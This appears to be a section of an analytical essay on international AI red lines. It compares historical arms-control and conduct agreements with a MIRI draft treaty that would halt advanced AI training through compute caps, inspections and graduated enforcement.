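In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. Ships and aircraft from both sides regularly harassed each other, and either government might have mistaken an accident for an attack. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles, but it did not require either side to give up any ships.

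Sean Lynn-Jones, who studied the agreement in 1985, judged that serious incidents had become much rarer, though the public evidence came mostly from American officials. The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union despite continued breaches. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, and Russian jets flew within about ten metres of the USS Donald Cook in 2016.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement had nearly all the conditions that help a line hold. Captains noticed breaches at once, the fleets expected to meet again soon, and neither side gained much by aiming guns at ships it didn't intend to sink. Officers from the two navies also met privately every year to go through complaints, so one bad encounter didn't have to end the agreement.

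The United States and China adopted similar rules for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015, with less success. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Beijing objects to the American patrols themselves, so it has less interest in making them safe. A shared rule about AI accidents could fail in the same way if one government thought the rule mainly made it safer for the other to continue its AI projects.

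### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, a year after Obama's warning, Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, outside Damascus. The American government counted more than 1,400 dead, though other estimates were lower. Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to authorise them and found little support. In September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014.

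By that measure the red line did far more than an air strike could have done, but it failed to stop chemical attacks. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted 336 during the war, about 90 per cent of them after Ghouta. Most involved chlorine, which Syria could legally keep for purposes such as water treatment but not use as a weapon. Syria had also kept some sarin or the means to make it, and used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

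The United States first launched missiles at Syria over chemical weapons that month, three years after the chlorine attacks began. If a round lasts a year, *k* was 3. Bashar al-Assad was also fighting for survival, and a ruler who may lose power within a year has a low *d*. Inspectors could verify the destruction of the weapons he had declared, but they could not control what he had hidden or his use of chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. Undeclared chips and computers sold for other purposes would leave similar gaps in an AI agreement.

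### The 2015 understanding on cyber-espionage

In September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Spying for national security remained acceptable. Washington had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and was openly considering sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

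The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private customers. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. The understanding probably contributed to the decline, but nobody can say how much.

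The agreement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was well beyond its bounds, and the next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies and their customers. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less good will to lose.

This line had a long *k*. FireEye's Mandiant division found that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2015 had typically gone unnoticed for 146 days. Even after discovering a theft, the victim had to show who was responsible and that they had acted for commercial gain. The motive was hard to prove because the same stolen design might help an air force or an aircraft manufacturer. A ban on AI research "for dominance" would have the same flaw, since it would also require proof of motive.

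### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published the sentence in its own account of the meeting. They signed no treaty and agreed on no inspections or penalties.

The Lima commitment still seems to stand, in that neither government has publicly renounced it and both have since used broader language. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called for AI development to remain "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*. The November understanding in Shenzhen, as Bessent described it, covers military decisions in general. Trump hasn't formally reaffirmed the Lima sentence in a published joint text, so it depends more on habit than on law.

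Habit might be enough here, because a state would gain so little from cheating. Suppose automating the launch decision would raise its payoff only from 3 to 3.2. With *P* still at 1, *d*ᵏ has to be only 0.09, and a state with a *d* of 0.8 would comply even if its rival took ten rounds to discover a breach. But the gain could grow in a crisis. A government that feared losing its command system to a cyberattack might want a machine that could retaliate without it, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. The statement also covers only the launch decision, so a president could keep to it by making that decision personally, even if an AI system had chosen which warnings to show him.

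Negotiators have made much less progress on conventional weapons, where autonomy offers a real advantage in battle. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to spend two more years on a possible accord, though governments had already been discussing the subject for more than a decade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States.

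### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. It urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure they were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". By the summer of 2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including Hendrycks, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The politicians the organisers highlighted were mostly former heads of state and former ministers, who can no longer commit their governments to an agreement.

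The organisers chose not to endorse any specific line. Their examples range from AI control of nuclear weapons to social scoring and self-replicating systems. They use "red line" to mean a prohibition, with or without a threatened response. This made the call easier to sign, but it left governments to settle all the difficult definitions.

By the end of 2026, the organisers hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Even complete success would only have started talks, with operational red lines still some years away. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and cyberattack, came up independently at their workshops. That suggests some agreement on what to worry about, at least among those who attended.

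By late November 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, and the five weeks left in the year were hardly enough to negotiate one. The closest they had come was a statement by 22 leaders, which the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched on 21 September. The leaders asked UN members to consider a new body that would write common standards, help to check compliance and convene governments once AI reached certain levels of capability. The statement didn't specify those levels and wasn't binding, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the listed signatories. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that on 24 November Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year.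 That would move the target to late 2027, after he leaves office at the end of December 2026.

### A draft treaty with numbers

Few people have written out what a binding agreement would contain. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft that borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. They admit the political will for it doesn't exist and suggest starting with transparency measures.

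The limits count the arithmetic operations used in training and the chips gathered in one place, measured in H100 equivalents:

| Activity | Rule | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Banned | Applies to the 50 to 100 models already above the main limit, among others |
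| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing | Only approved methods |
| Training with less than 10²² | Free | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents together | Only at declared sites open to inspectors | About $500,000 worth of chips in 2025 |

The limits on chips and training support each other. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster is of little use for cheating. Members would have 120 days to gather larger clusters into declared sites and register every chip. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

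The enforcement steps begin lower than the example ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*:

1. A worried member notifies the other side, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation doesn't satisfy it, the member can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year.
3. After finding a violation, an Executive Council can order closer monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions.
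4. As a last resort, members can take "Protective Actions", from cyberattack to military strikes on AI hardware.

A state that takes a Protective Action must publicly explain its purpose, name the activity it is targeting and say what would lead it to end the action. This deals with a major weakness of covert sabotage, which leaves the target to guess what it did wrong.

The weak point is the Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. It decides by consensus, so either can block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. But a member with "credible evidence" may take Protective Actions before the Council reviews them, again by consensus. In a dispute between the two countries, each would therefore judge the evidence for itself, much as under MAIM. Members also promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, but it is hard to imagine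 an American president keeping that promise after China had destroyed a data centre in Texas. The procedure looks more workable when both countries agree that a third is cheating.

### Who has to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. A two-country agreement would delay competitors but couldn't last unless more countries joined.

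They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and press reluctant ones with sanctions. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced AI chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. It could accept the rules without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea withdrew and tested one. The world has lived with those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think it couldn't survive even one exception to the rules on superintelligence.

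The Global Call's organisers point to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller countries and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever others do, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out about 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers. Smaller countries could still help by defining terms and hosting inspectors, and those that supply parts for chip production have some leverage over both superpowers.

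The treaty is designed to be difficult to leave. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters under supervision, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. A government that left in order to build superintelligence would presumably keep its chips, so in practice the other members would use this rule to judge when to act.

### Changing the limits as algorithms improve

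A fixed limit on training gets looser every year, because the number of operations needed for a given capability falls, to a third each year by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After four years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 81 times as many. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level below which training is initially unrestricted. They would also have to cut the allowance of 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

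The draft therefore bans research that would make frontier AI more efficient, in addition to banning large training runs. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might be workable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But a few people using ordinary computers might escape notice, and many scientists would object to the ban on principle. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

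To account for any progress that still occurs, a technical body would test newly trained models and adjust the limits. In an emergency its director could tighten them at once, but only for 30 days unless the Council agreed to keep the change. A superpower that preferred the old limit could veto the change and wait for the 30 days to end. Reopening the limits also gives each side a regular chance to bargain for an advantage, so a technical correction could turn into a dispute about who is ahead. Under an automatic formula, such as cutting the limit by a fixed share each year unless both sides agree to stop, a veto would keep the cuts going instead of blocking them. But the formula could ban harmless work if progress turned out slower than expected.

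### Whether threats lead to treaties or poison them

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" because the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections. They add that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop violations, so governments could later use the tools of sabotage to enforce a treaty.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are less hopeful. They rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage and low in one with an agreed halt, though these ratings are their own judgement. For threats of sabotage to work, security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in, and they doubt this balance would last. They list how to move from mutual threats to a verified agreement as an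 open research question.

The two camps differ less than they seem to, because both rely on the threat of force. MIRI's draft treaty includes sabotage and military strikes, and Scher and colleagues say that deterrence is core to its effectiveness. They would have states agree on the rules first and use force only to uphold them, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threats to come first and help produce the rules.

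The repeated-game condition shows why the order might matter. A threat supports an agreement only if its harm falls mainly on states that break the agreement. If a threat of sabotage makes a breakdown worse, so that *P* falls from 1 to 0, the required *d*ᵏ drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and restraint gets easier. But if the same threat also makes each side spend heavily on protection and live in fear even while both comply, *R* might fall from 3 to 2. The required *d*ᵏ then rises to 0.6, making restraint harder than it was without any threat.

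There is some historical support for both camps. Syria agreed to disarm after a threat of air strikes, and the cyber understanding came after a threat of sanctions. Both deals took only weeks to conclude and then gradually weakened. The naval agreement arose from a danger that both sides wanted to reduce, and it lasted much longer. But it also required much less of them, so the comparison can't show that the threats caused the other two deals to fail.

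Iraq shows more clearly the danger of mixing inspection with attack. UN inspectors began searching for its banned weapons in 1991 and left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for obstructing them. The next month, American officials admitted that their intelligence services had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. Inspectors didn't return for almost four years. An AI treaty would require each side to register the location of every large cluster, and the register would also be a list of targets. A government whose data centres were already under attack would have good reason to refuse, so the two sides would probably have to stop the sabotage before they could exchange lists.
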